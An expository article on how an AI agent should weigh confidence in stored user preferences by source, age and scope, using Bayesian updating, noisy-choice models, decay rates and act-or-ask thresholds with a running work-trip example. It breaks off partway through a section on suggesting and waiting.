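# How confident an AI agent should be in its model of a user's preferences, and how that confidence should change what it does

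## What an agent's preference model contains and what confidence in it means

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person, such as searching, comparing options, filling in forms and sometimes spending money. Few requests spell out everything the person cares about, so the agent needs a stored account of what they want. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes the agent as a policy π(a | s, h, p), which picks an action a given the state s of the world around the agent, the agent's own internal state h, and a representation p of the user's preferences. Two people can make the same request and get different results because p differs. But p is an estimate. Any part of it may be wrong or out of date, and an agent that treats every part as equally certain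 will eventually book the wrong thing without hesitating.

### A work trip and four entries

Take an assistant that has to book a flight and a hotel for a three-day conference in another city. It holds four claims about the traveller:

- "vegetarian", which the user stated last month
- "aisle seat", which the user stated three years ago
- "hotel near the venue", which the agent inferred from two earlier bookings
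- "economy class", a default

The agent's *principal* is the person it acts for. Usually the principal is also the person typing, and can be called "the user", but they are different people when, say, a secretary uses the assistant to book for a manager. The *preference model* is everything the agent has stored about what the user wants, whether in a database, a page of notes or a searchable log of old conversations. Each claim in it is a *preference entry*, so the trip involves four.

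An entry's *provenance* is where it came from. An *explicit preference* is one the user stated directly. An *inferred preference* is one the agent derived from the user's choices, from context or from the user's resemblance to other people. A *default* is a value the agent uses because it knows nothing about this user on the point. Xu and colleagues note that explicit preferences are often highly informative but few, so agents also need to infer preferences. This creates a risk of *over-inference*, asserting something about a user that the evidence does not support. For example, two hotel bookings may support "has twice stayed near the venue" but not "dislikes walking".

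*Confidence* is the probability the agent gives to an entry being true of the user now, in the present situation. For example, the agent can be sure that the user said "aisle seat" three years ago but much less sure that the user wants an aisle seat on this flight.

*Exploratory appetite* is how willing the user is to be offered things outside their known preferences. It is easy to mistake for low confidence in the agent's preference model. Two users may both reliably book hotels near the venue, but one might enjoy hearing about an odd little hotel across the river while the other would find the suggestion a nuisance.

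### Source and age

Every entry in the preference model has a source (stated, inferred or default) and, separately, an age. A *stale preference* is an entry from any of these sources that was once right but may no longer hold.

| Provenance | Recent | Old |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the user | "vegetarian", last month | "aisle seat", three years ago |
| Inferred from behaviour | "hotel near the venue", if both bookings date from this year | the same entry, if both bookings predate a knee injury or a new job |
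| Set as a default | "economy class", if the employer's travel policy is current | the same entry, if the policy has changed since someone set it |

The columns show age, which the agent can read from a time stamp, but it can only suspect that a preference is stale. A user who prefers aisle seats may still prefer them in thirty years, and one recorded as vegetarian could have started eating meat last week. An entry that was never right, such as a misheard request, is an error rather than a stale preference, although the agent may have trouble telling the two apart.

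*Accretion Representation for Scrutable Student Modelling* (Kay, 2000) describes a tutoring system that keeps time-stamped evidence about each attribute of a student and interprets it only when a teaching program needs a value. Personis, a general framework for user models, also labels each time-stamped item with the application that supplied it and the type of evidence, such as explicit (Personis, *Introduction*). An agent that keeps evidence this way doesn't have to settle on a conclusion early. If it stores only "aisle seat: 70%", it cannot later tell whether the 70% came from an old statement or a weak inference, which would need to be corrected in different ways.

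Some current systems make fewer distinctions. The voice assistant framework in *VISAGENT* (2026) keeps stated preferences, recurring choices and temporary task context in three separate stores so that the agent does not treat them as equivalent. This is practical, but it defines the first two stores by where the information came from and the third by how long it applies.

### Why a default is not evidence about this user

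An observation is evidence for or against a claim about someone only if the claim's truth affects how likely the observation is. The agent would have the entry "Economy class" in its preference model whether the user loves economy, hates it or has never thought about it, so the entry is not evidence about the user.

A default can still deserve high confidence. If 95% of the company's employees fly economy without complaint, an agent can sensibly start out 95% confident that a new employee will too. But that figure is based on other employees, so one remark from the new employee should override it.

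*User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) describes the oldest working example, a program called Grundy that recommended novels. Grundy stored each fact about a user as an attribute, a value, a confidence rating from 0 to 1000, and the justifications. Every new user began with a profile labelled ANY-PERSON, which filled in middling values at very low ratings so that specific information could replace them immediately. In one sample profile, "nationality: USA" came from ANY-PERSON and had a rating of 100, while "education: 5", which followed from the user calling herself an intellectual, had a rating of 900.

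An agent can also mistake its own defaults for evidence of the user's preferences. Suppose the assistant books economy ten times by default and later infers from its log that the user prefers economy. The log is little or no evidence of that, because the assistant's default produced the bookings. Acceptance of a default is evidence of a preference only if the user saw the choice and could easily have changed it. The inferred preference for a "hotel near the venue" has a similar problem if a conference organiser made those two bookings, since they would then reflect the organiser's taste.

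### Strength, likelihood, support and scope

The question "How sure are we that she wants this?" can mean at least four different things, and an agent that stores one number for all of them will make errors that are hard to trace.

How strongly the user prefers something is a fact about the user, and it determines how bad a mistake would be. "Vegetarian" is probably a strong preference and "aisle seat" a mild one, so an agent that is 90% confident of both should still take more care over the meal. Grundy recorded the value of a preference (from −5 to +5 on most scales) separately from its confidence rating, but it could still make an extreme claim about an individual from a group label. In that same sample profile, it gave the user the lowest possible tolerance for violence, −5, with a rating of 597, only because it had classed her as a woman.

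Confidence can also mean the likelihood that a particular choice will please the user. This depends on the entry in the preference model and on everything else about the option. The agent may be 95% sure that the user prefers aisle seats and reasonably expect only a 60% chance that the user will be content with an aisle seat in the last row beside the toilets. A choice can also please the user even if the entry behind it is wrong, since plenty of people who are not vegetarians are happy with a vegetarian dinner.

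How well the evidence supports that likelihood is a separate question. Hill (2019) illustrates this with two urns of black and white balls. You have seen two draws from the first urn, one of them black, and a million draws from the second, half of them black. You might put the chance that the next ball is black at one half for both urns, but you have far more evidence for the second. A few more draws could change your estimate for the first urn a lot but would barely change your estimate for the second. "Hotel near the venue", which is based on two bookings, is much closer to the first urn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) adds that evidence can be balanced because there is too little of it, or because there is plenty and it conflicts. An agent might estimate a 50% chance that a user wants a hotel near the venue either because the user has no hotel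 history or because they have stayed near the venue ten times and far from it ten times.

The last part of an entry is its *scope*, the situations in which it applies. A preference for a "hotel near the venue" may be true of conferences but irrelevant to a family holiday. In *HabitusMem*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a memory system in which every record has four fields: the claim, the evidence for it, its scope, and its status. The status is active, superseded by a later preference, or retracted because the user asked the assistant to stop using it. In one of their examples, a user orders oat milk for a single delivery. The record keeps the exact quantity but has the scope "this delivery only", so it does not affect the next order. In another, a vegetarian preference belongs to the user's partner.

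Confidence refers to the present situation, so an entry that is out of scope should get low confidence now without losing any in other situations. This requires storing scope separately. Suppose the agent's model contains the entry "hotel near the venue", but the user picks a hotel by the airport because of a 6 a.m. flight. If the agent stores only a single number per entry, it can only lower that number for every future trip, whereas a scope field lets it record the early flight as an exception.

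### Missing knowledge and real variability

An assistant that puts the chance that the user wants a hotel near the venue at 70% needs more than that number to decide what to do. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Vision*, a short paper for an October 2026 conference on ubiquitous computing, because the evidence behind a prediction also matters. They discuss proactive home assistants, which act or make suggestions without waiting for a request. Such an assistant might predict with equal likelihood that two users want the lights dimmed, basing one prediction on many evenings of that user's own behaviour in the same circumstances and the other mainly on what people in general do. An and colleagues would let the assistant adjust the lights for the first user but only suggest it to the second.

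An agent may assign a middling likelihood to a preference for two reasons. The user may have a settled preference that the agent hasn't found out, or the user's wishes may vary, so that there is no settled preference to find. Statisticians call the first epistemic uncertainty and the second aleatoric uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might be at fifty-fifty on both, but could settle the meaning of the word by looking it up in a dictionary.

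In the trip example, whether the agent should ask a question depends on why it is uncertain. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of comparable travellers always want to stay near the venue and the other 30% never do. For a new user the agent starts at 70%, and asking "do you usually like to stay near the venue?" brings it close to certainty for this trip and later ones. For a user who stayed near the venue on 14 of 20 past trips, with no visible pattern, the agent also starts at 70%. This user answers "usually", which leaves the agent at 70%. The *value of asking* is the expected gain from learning the user's answer before acting, without subtracting the burden of interrupting the user. It is high for the new user and close to zero for the returning one. For cases like the returning user's, An and colleagues suggest that the assistant stop looking for a single preferred action. It could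 rotate among acceptable options, choose whichever is easiest to reverse, or ask only when the consequences are substantial.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman report a standard Bayesian reply that if the agent must decide now, with no chance to ask or wait, the source of its uncertainty may make no difference and the likelihood is all it needs. That seems right, so the distinction between sources of uncertainty is useful when the agent can delay, ask, or learn something for next time, which a booking assistant usually can.

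A harder objection is that the line between the two kinds of uncertainty can move. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that apparent randomness can vanish when the learner gets one more feature of each case. The veteran's 14 out of 20 might become fully predictable once the agent knows on which trips the user was speaking in the morning. An and colleagues count choices that depend on "factors unavailable to the assistant" as a kind of variability that more questions may not remove, but the agent can easily ask what the choice depends on. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that, for conversational agents in general, a clarifying question can make reducible what looked irreducible. Even the veteran can answer "where would you like to stay this time?" if they have made up their mind. The answer settles this booking and little beyond it, so the claim that questions cannot reduce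 real variability holds only for questions about standing preferences.

The two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to measure separately. Kirchhof and colleagues cite tests of a wide range of standard methods in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so the methods were in effect measuring the same thing. An assistant would need better methods before it could claim to know which kind it faced.

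An and colleagues' paper is a proposal and contains no experiment. The nearest evidence comes from *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026), in which annotators read 500 dialogues and chose between replies that handled a remembered preference differently. They favoured acting on the preference outright in 90.4% of cases when the user had stated it and nothing contradicted it, 8.5% when the evidence was ambiguous, and 6.2% when the user had since revised it. People seem to want an agent's behaviour to depend on the evidence for a preference, at least when they judge written conversations. But the study did not compare preferences inferred from individual history with equally likely ones inferred from group patterns, so it did not test the more specific claim.

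### What it means for confidence to be calibrated

All of this assumes that the agent's confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that it matches how often the agent is right. About 80% of the entries it holds at 80% should prove correct. Calibration is a property of many entries together, so one wrong entry held at 80% doesn't show that the agent is miscalibrated. About one in five such entries should be wrong.

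Suppose an assistant has 80% confidence in each of 100 entries about its users' preferences, and the users confirm 80 of them. Its confidence matches its accuracy overall, but not for each type of entry. Of the 50 entries that users had stated, 48 (96%) were right, and of the 50 that the assistant had inferred, 32 (64%) were right. The assistant was underconfident in the stated entries and overconfident in the inferred ones, and the two errors cancelled out in the total. Calibration therefore has to be checked separately for stated, inferred and default entries, and for old and recent ones.

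Two recent uses of related terms could mislead here. Dey and colleagues report "strategy calibration", the share of replies whose approach (acting, asking, hedging and so on) suits the state of the evidence. This is worth measuring, but it doesn't involve probabilities. Lu and colleagues present their memory records as beliefs and give a Bayesian formula as the rationale, but they state plainly that the system computes no numerical posteriors (probabilities updated on the evidence). Its records describe the support for a claim in words. Only an agent's behaviour can show whether it treats an entry marked "inferred from two bookings" as 60% or 95% likely.

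## Formal models of how source and age set confidence

The standard way to set confidence in an entry from its source and age is to treat the user's preferences as hidden and changeable, and whatever the user says or does as evidence of them. For a seat preference, the agent holds one probability for "aisle" and another for "window". It revises both when new evidence arrives and, more slowly, as time passes without any.

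### Updating a belief about a hidden state

Write z for what the user wants at a given moment (the *state*), o for an observation such as a remark or a booking, and b for the agent's belief, which gives every possible state a probability. The Bayesian formula behind HabitusMem, the memory system that Lu and colleagues built, then reads as follows for preferences with separate values:

new b(z) ∝ p(o | z) × Σ p(z | z′) × old b(z′)

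The sum runs over all the states z′ the user might have been in before, and "∝" means that the agent rescales the results so that they add up to one. The old belief, b(z′), is the *prior*. The *transition*, p(z | z′), is the chance that a user who was in state z′ is now in state z. The *likelihood*, p(o | z), is how probable the observation o would be if the user were in state z.

Suppose an agent is 80% confident that a traveller prefers aisle seats to window seats, the only alternative. A year later, the agent assumes a 10% chance that the preference has flipped, in either direction. Even without new evidence, its confidence in "aisle" should fall to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. The traveller then books a window seat. If travellers who prefer the aisle do this on 27% of flights and those who prefer the window do it on 73%, confidence in "aisle" drops to 51%. An agent that ruled out any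 change over the year would still be 60% confident, because it would not have discounted the older evidence.

Doing this for a whole preference model at once is infeasible. Fifty yes-or-no entries can combine in about 10¹⁵ ways, and Lu and colleagues call exact inference over conversation histories intractable. Most practical designs instead keep a separate confidence for each entry, which takes little computation but loses the connections between entries. That loss matters when the user moves house, as explained below.

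### What a statement is worth

People misspeak or speak loosely, and a user who says "aisle, please" may mean only this flight or be booking for a colleague. A statement is therefore noisy evidence, and its strength depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability that the user would say it if it were true divided by the probability that they would say it if it weren't.

Suppose 38% of travellers who prefer the aisle say so while setting up an assistant, and 2% of travellers who don't prefer it also say they do. Bayes' rule multiplies the agent's prior odds by the ratio of these rates, which is 19, so an agent that starts at even odds moves to 19 to 1, or 95%. The statement is strong evidence even though most travellers who prefer the aisle never mention it. It would be weaker evidence if the 2% were higher, for instance because the assistant often mishears or the account belongs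 to a secretary.

Silence is weak evidence too. On the same figures, 62% of users who prefer aisle seats and 98% of the others say nothing, so when a user had the chance to mention seats and didn't, the agent should lower its confidence that they prefer the aisle from 50% to 39%.

### What a choice is worth

For choices, the usual likelihood is the *noisy-choice model*, also called Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that people tend to pick what is better for them but don't always manage it, and that better options are exponentially more likely to be picked. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the general form, which in the simplest case is

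P(choice c) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

where r(c) is how good option c is for this person, the sum runs over all the options c′ that were available, and β sets how reliably the person picks the better one. At β = 0 the person chooses at random and the choice is no evidence of anything. As β grows without limit the person always takes the best option, and each choice becomes a hard constraint on what they can want. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula as the least committal description (the one with maximum entropy) of somebody who on average gets within a fixed distance of the best available reward.

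Suppose a hotel near the venue is worth one unit more than a distant one to people who like to be close, and one unit less to people who don't. With β = 1, the first group picks the near hotel 73% of the time and the second 27%. The likelihood ratio is about 2.7, so seeing a user book the near hotel once raises an agent's confidence that they like to be close from 50% to 73%.

The options a user had matter as much as the one they chose. If the near hotel was the only one with rooms left, the booking is no evidence about what the user wants. If other hotels had rooms but the near one was cheaper, by an amount worth one more unit, people who like to be close pick it 88% of the time and the others pick it half the time. The ratio falls to 1.8 because price explains much of the choice. Jeon and colleagues warn that an agent usually has to guess which options a person considered, and that a wrong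 guess leads to wrong conclusions about what they want. A booking assistant has some advantage because it can store the list of hotels it showed.

Jeon and colleagues claim more broadly that many other kinds of behaviour fit the same formula once someone identifies the alternatives. Switching a robot off is a choice over letting it carry on. A statement is a choice among things the person could have said, and its value is the average value of the outcomes consistent with it. By the same reasoning, a user who cancels a booking the agent has just made could have let it stand, so the cancellation is also evidence about what the user wants from the next booking.

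But using a single β for all of these would be a mistake. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that fitting β to real data for each type of feedback improves what the agent learns, and that overestimating it can have dire effects. The most informative type of feedback can also change. When people act far from optimally, the agent learns more from comparisons between two options than from demonstrations, in which a person shows how to do the task. In the hotel example, an agent that assumes β = 2 when the true value is 1 will be 98% confident after two bookings that justify only 88%.

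### Adding evidence up without counting it twice

Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. The *log-odds* of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), which is 0 at 50%, 1 at 73%, 2 at 88% and 2.9 at 95%. Each independent piece of evidence adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. In the examples above, the statement adds 2.9 and each hotel booking adds 1, so about three such bookings support an entry as strongly as one statement. Source should affect confidence through how much better the evidence fits one hypothesis than the other, so there is no need for a separate rule that "stated beats inferred", and a careful choice made many times can outweigh an offhand remark.

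"Independent" here means that once the user's true preference is fixed, one observation doesn't make the other more likely. Two bookings that a user made in the same minute for the same conference series aren't independent, and neither are an inferred entry and the bookings it was inferred from.

The second failure is easy to build into an agent by accident. Two near-venue bookings give log-odds of 2, or 88%, and the agent writes "prefers hotels near the venue" into its memory. A month later it reads that line as a fact about the user, adds it to the evidence from the same two bookings, and arrives at log-odds of 4, or 98%. One more round gives 99.8%, even though the user has provided no new evidence.

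HabitusMem avoids one route to this error by rewriting its memory from the raw log whenever the history or the request changes, and by keeping no conclusions between requests. This defence is reasonable but incomplete. If the log includes the assistant's own replies, the agent can treat a line such as "since you like to be near the venue" as evidence about the user unless it knows who wrote the line.

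### Equal predictions with unequal support

The hotel calculation compared two fixed preferences the user might have. An agent can also estimate the share of trips on which the user will pick a near-venue hotel, treating every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start. After k near-venue bookings out of n, its best estimate m is (k + 1) / (n + 2). The standard deviation, which measures how far off that estimate could plausibly be, is the square root of m(1 − m) / (n + 3).

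| Bookings near the venue | Estimated share | Standard deviation | Estimate after one distant booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| 30 of 40 | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.72 |

This is the same situation as Hill's pair of urns, with a formula added. How confident the agent should be also depends on how the entry is worded. For the entry "will book near the venue next time", it should be about 75% confident for both users. For "books near the venue more often than not", it should be 87.5% confident for the first user and over 99.9% for the second, because the second user's 40 trips make a true share below one half very unlikely.

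### How confidence should fall with age

Everything so far concerns the likelihood, but age affects confidence through the transition. In the simplest model, the user forms the preference afresh an average of r times a year, and each fresh preference agrees with the stored entry with probability b. This b is the *base rate*, the confidence the agent would have in the entry if it knew nothing about this user's preference.

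The chance that no redraw has happened after t years is e^(−rt). In that case the agent's starting confidence, c0, still stands. Otherwise the entry is right with probability b. Adding the two cases gives

c(t) = c0 × e^(−rt) + b × (1 − e^(−rt)) = b + (c0 − b)e^(−rt)

So the gap between the agent's confidence and the base rate shrinks exponentially, and an old entry fades back into a default.

For example, the user stated the preference in the "aisle seat" entry three years ago. If c0 is 0.95, b is 0.5, and the gap between confidence and b halves every two years, then r is about 0.35. After three years, 35% of the gap is left, so confidence is 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.35 = 0.66. The agent should still favour the aisle, but only slightly.

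A common shortcut is to multiply the confidence itself by the decay factor, which sends it towards zero. This is right only if the base rate is close to zero, as it might be for "wants this one particular hotel". For the aisle seat, it would give 0.95 × 0.35 = 0.34. If there are only aisle and window seats, an agent that is 34% confident in "aisle" is 66% confident in "window", so time alone would have turned a request for aisle seats into evidence for window seats.

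The same arithmetic appears in research on how people and animals judge a changing world. *Optimal models of decision-making in dynamic environments* (Kilpatrick, Holmes and colleagues, 2018) reviews tasks such as watching a cloud of dots whose direction of drift can switch without warning. The ideal observer first discounts its old belief according to the *hazard rate*, the chance of a switch between one observation and the next, and then adds the new evidence at full strength. At a hazard rate of zero it discounts nothing, and at one half only the latest observation counts. With two possible directions, a switch always changes the direction, while a redraw with b at one half changes it only half the time, so r is twice the hazard rate.

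Two consequences carry over to preferences. First, strong beliefs lose a larger share of their log-odds than weak ones. The aisle entry's log-odds fall from 2.9 to 0.66 in three years, which is 22% of the original value, while an entry that started at 70% confidence would keep 34%. Second, confidence levels off however much evidence arrives, so an agent that reaches 99.99% about a changeable preference has left the transition out of its model. If the user repeats "aisle seat" every year, with the two-year half-life and the ratio of 19 used above, the agent's confidence never rises above about 99% and falls back to about 85% before each repetition.

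### Why each kind of preference needs its own rate

Setting r too high causes different errors from setting it too low, as *Analyzing dynamic decision-making models using Chapman-Kolmogorov equations* (2019) shows for an observer with a mistaken hazard rate. An observer who overestimates the rate discards good evidence and is misled by noise in the latest observations, while one who underestimates it is slow to notice a real change. An agent that uses one rate for all preferences will overestimate how quickly a user's diet changes and underestimate how quickly their mood for reading does.

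The base rate varies too. *Stochastic models of evidence accumulation in changing environments* (2015) treats equal rates of switching between two states as a special case. When the rates are unequal, r is their sum and b is the rate of switching into the preference divided by r. If 1% of non-vegetarians become vegetarian each year and 9% of vegetarians stop, then b is 0.1, r is 0.1 a year, and confidence in an entry falls from 95% to 73% after three years. If the agent had used the aisle seat's two-year half-life instead, its confidence would have fallen to 40%, and it might have booked a meal with meat.

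An agent isn't told how often a user's preferences change, so it has to estimate the rates. *Evidence accumulation and change rate inference in dynamic environments* (2016) discusses observers that learn the rate of change from what they see, and do better with more measurements. But one traveller may change seat preference only once in a decade, which is far too little to learn from. An agent would have to pool data from many users to get a starting rate for each kind of preference, then adjust it for the individual. The later section on studies of people covers how often preferences do change.

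The formula also assumes that a redraw is equally likely every year, which is probably false. If some people change their minds often and others hardly ever, a preference that a user has kept confirming for ten years most likely belongs to someone who rarely changes their mind. The agent's confidence in it should therefore fade more slowly than its confidence in a new preference.

News about changes in a user's life is the most useful information, and time stamps miss it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for outdated memories, describes a user who lives in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. The user never says they have left Seattle, but anyone would conclude it. In another case, a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. The entry about cycling may be only weeks old, so judging it by age alone would suggest it is still current.

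In the model, such an event raises the chance of a redraw for one step, and only for the entries it affects. Say an agent is 90% confident that the user shops at the corner supermarket, with a base rate of 10%. A month of ordinary ageing at a two-year half-life lowers that to 88%. If the user has moved house and the agent puts a 90% chance on the habit having been redrawn, confidence should drop immediately to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. Confidence that the user is vegetarian should barely change. Ageing each entry separately cannot produce this difference, because it takes no account of the fact that supermarket choice depends on address and diet mostly doesn't. Chao and colleagues class these indirect cases, where a change in one fact undermines an entry about another, as the harder kind. The broken leg suspends the cycling preference without ending it, so the old confidence should largely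 return when the leg heals.

### A simpler score and what it means

*Metadata-Annotated Preference Memory Architecture for Recommendation Systems* (2026), an anonymous design disclosure on the Technical Disclosure Commons site, describes an untested recommender that stores preferences as sentences with metadata. It computes an "effective preference weight" for each preference from a confidence that decays with time, a multiplier that depends on whether the preference was explicit or inferred, and a discount for *satiation*, meaning that the user has had a lot of this lately. A language model uses the weights to rank candidates, and thresholds on the weight can decide a preference's lifecycle state.

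The weight makes sense as a measure of how much a preference should count in the next ranking. A user who loves Thai food but has seen Thai restaurants all week may well want a break from them. For example, if her preference has a decayed confidence of 0.9, a multiplier of 1 for an explicit statement and a satiation discount of 0.4, its weight is 0.36. It would be wrong to read this as a 36% chance that she likes Thai food, because she almost certainly does.

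The source multiplier is a problem even without satiation. Suppose an agent infers that a user prefers the aisle with probability 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for the window. Halving both because they were inferred gives 0.4 and 0.1, which add up to only 0.5. If the 0.8 already accounted for the weakness of the evidence, halving it also discounts that evidence twice. Halving the log-odds instead would give 0.67 and 0.33, which at least add up to 1. A cleaner design stores the probability that the preference holds and computes the ranking weight from it, with satiation as a separate input. The agent can then check the probability against users' answers, which it couldn't do with a weight such as 0.36.

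### When no hypothesis is right

Bayesian updating divides all of an agent's belief among the hypotheses the agent has. If they are all wrong, the least bad one still ends up with the most belief, and more data doesn't fix this.

In an invented example, an agent considers only two explanations of a user's hotel choices: closeness to the venue and price. On each of five trips it offers a near hotel, a cheap hotel and a quiet one, and the user, who cares about sleep, always books the quiet one. The quiet hotel happens to be slightly closer than the cheap one. Under "closeness" the near, cheap and quiet hotels are worth 1, 0 and 0.2, under "price" they are worth 0, 1 and 0, and β is fixed at 3. Each quiet booking is improbable under both explanations, with a probability of 8% under closeness and 4.5% under price. After five bookings the agent is 94% confident that the user wants to be near the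 venue. It predicts with 83% confidence that the user will book the near hotel next time, although they have turned it down on every trip.

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, studied a small drone that has to predict where a walking person will go. They interpreted β, which earlier work had treated as the person's degree of rationality, as the robot's confidence in its own model of the person. Someone who swerves around a coffee spill, for example, looks irrational because the spill is missing from the robot's model. The robot holds a belief over about ten possible values of β and updates it every time the person takes a step. Steps that fit the model shift the belief towards high values and sharpen the predictions, while steps that don't fit shift it towards low values and spread the predictions out. Between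 observations, the robot lets the belief drift back towards an even spread across the values, so old evidence of a good fit counts for less, much as an old preference does.

They tested this by replaying 48 walks by 16 people to a simulated drone. When the drone's model was complete, estimating β made little difference. When the model omitted a spill, the drone that estimated β generally kept further from the walker than drones with β fixed high or low, and arrived sooner. When the model omitted the walker's destination, all three drones kept similar distances from the walker, but the one that estimated β arrived several seconds sooner.

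*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to preferences. Its robot arm holds a joint belief over what the person wants and over β. If β is near zero, every hypothesis gives the person's behaviour the same probability, so observing that behaviour doesn't change the robot's belief about preferences. In the hotel example, an agent that considers both β = 0 and β = 3 is over 99.9% sure after five quiet bookings that β = 0. Its belief returns to 50% each for closeness and price, and it gives each of the three hotels a one-in-three chance of being the next choice. The agent still doesn't know that the user wants quiet, but it is no longer confident in something false. When β is low for every hypothesis, Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot stop and ask, or in some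 settings ignore the input.

In the first experiment, 12 people guided the arm as it carried a cup of coffee across a table. When they steered clear of a laptop, which the robot's model included, 10 of the 12 demonstrations produced high confidence in the right preference. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the model left out, the robot's belief spread over all its hypotheses at the lowest values of β. In a later study, 12 participants pushed the arm to correct it mid-task. For corrections that the model couldn't explain, an arm that estimated how well its model fit ended up significantly closer to the intended behaviour than one with a fixed β, and participants reported less unwanted learning. For corrections that the model could explain, the two did equally well.

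In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) track a person's goal and β jointly as a hidden state because both can change. They run the predictions 125 times a second.

A wrong model can still fit a user's behaviour well, in which case β does not reveal the error. From a different starting position, some of Bobu and colleagues' participants kept the cup away from their bodies by a route that also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. Similarly, when a railway station and a venue are next door to each other, an agent can't tell which one a traveller wants to be near. Only a trip where they are far apart can show which. Bobu and colleagues expect this problem to grow as the space of hypotheses gets richer, which is a concern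 for agents built on language models because these models can generate a plausible reason for almost any choice.

Sparse data is another obstacle. The motion-capture system in the drone study measured the walker's position about 235 times a second, so a bad fit showed up quickly. A booking assistant might see four hotel choices a year. It would have to estimate fit across many kinds of choice, or across many users, before it could infer much from a low β about one person's hotel choices.

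## Formal models of when to act, suggest, ask or wait

An assistant that is 66% confident that a user wants an aisle seat still has to decide whether to book one or ask. The decision depends on how much the user would benefit from the right booking, how bad a wrong one would be, and how much trouble it would be to ask.

### The confidence needed to act

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) set out the standard calculation for deciding whether software should act, ask or wait. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software can take the next step. The paper's example was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook email program. LookOut used the text of each email to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar with the details filled in.

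The user either has the goal or doesn't, and the software either acts or doesn't, which makes four outcomes. Let p be the probability that the user has the goal. Let B be how much better acting is than doing nothing if they have it, and L how much worse acting is if they don't. Acting is better on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × L, which rearranges to

p > L / (L + B)

For the work trip, suppose a correct booking gains 10, a wrong one loses 30, and leaving the booking to the user counts as zero. These figures are invented, as are the others in the trip example. The threshold is 30/(10 + 30), so the agent should book only if it is more than 75% confident.

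Horvitz points out that the threshold depends on the situation. An unwanted calendar window does more harm when the user is absorbed in something else, so the threshold rises. Failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry, so the threshold falls. In the trip example, if the cheap fares end tonight and missing a wanted flight would lose the user 10, then B becomes 20 and the threshold drops to 60%.

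Opposite mistakes can also differ in severity. Serving meat to a vegetarian is much worse than serving a vegetarian meal to someone who eats meat. Suppose the first mistake scores −30, the second −2, and the right meal 10. The vegetarian meal then has the higher expected score whenever the chance that the user is vegetarian exceeds 23%. So an agent whose confidence in an old "vegetarian" entry has fallen to 40% should still order the vegetarian meal, even though it thinks the user probably eats meat.

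### What an answer is worth

Let U be how much better a proposed action is for the user than doing nothing. Without asking, the agent can act and expect E[U], the average of U weighted by probability, or do nothing and get zero. If the user's answer reveals U, the agent can act only when U is positive, and expects E[max(U, 0)]. The value of asking is the difference:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The value of the answer is never negative, because at worst the agent learns nothing useful. With one possible gain and one possible loss, it is the smaller of p × B and (1 − p) × L. Below the action threshold, asking lets the agent make good bookings it would have passed up, and above the threshold it prevents bad ones. The value is highest at the threshold, where it is 7.5 for the trip.

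If a question costs c, the agent should ask when p lies between c/B and 1 − c/L. With a cost of 1.5, it should ask between 15% and 95%, act above 95%, and do nothing below 15%. The table compares the expected result of acting at once with that of asking first, minus the cost of the question. The 66% is the confidence that remains in a statement made three years ago, the 75% comes from two out of two bookings being near the venue, and the 98% is an assumed figure for a recent statement.

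| Entry | Confidence | Ask first | Act, if a mistake costs 30 | Act, if a mistake costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle seat | 66% | 5.1 | −3.6 | 5.9 |
| Hotel near the venue | 75% | 6.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| Vegetarian | 98% | 8.3 | 9.2 | 9.8 |

When the loss from a mistake is 30, the agent should ask about the seat and the hotel and act on the diet. When the loss is only 2, asking is worthwhile only if the agent's confidence is between 15% and 25%, so it should act on all three. If the loss is less than about 1.8, asking is not worthwhile at any level of confidence. Even when a mistake would lose 30, the agent should not ask if the user is giving a talk and the loss from interrupting is 8, because an answer is worth at most 7.5.

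These figures assume that the user answers correctly. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, allow for wrong answers in a related problem, where an agent must decide whether a remark that contradicts a stored preference is a real change of mind. They prove that asking beats every rule that doesn't ask if the penalty for asking, as a fraction of the penalty for a mistake, plus the chance of a wrong answer is below the error rate of the best such rule. For example, if users answer wrongly 3% of the time and the penalty for asking is a tenth of the penalty for a mistake, asking is better when the best rule that doesn't ask errs more than 13% of the time. The result treats all mistakes as equally bad, which isn't true of bookings. But the reasoning is general, because an answer gives the agent new evidence, while a better rule can only make better use of the evidence it already has.

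### Suggesting and waiting

The survey *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, September 2026) gives the agent four modes: stay silent, ask, assist (offer information, a suggestion or a draft that the user can reject) or act. In the simplest version of its model, the expected value of each mode is a linear function of p, and the agent picks the mode with the highest expected value.

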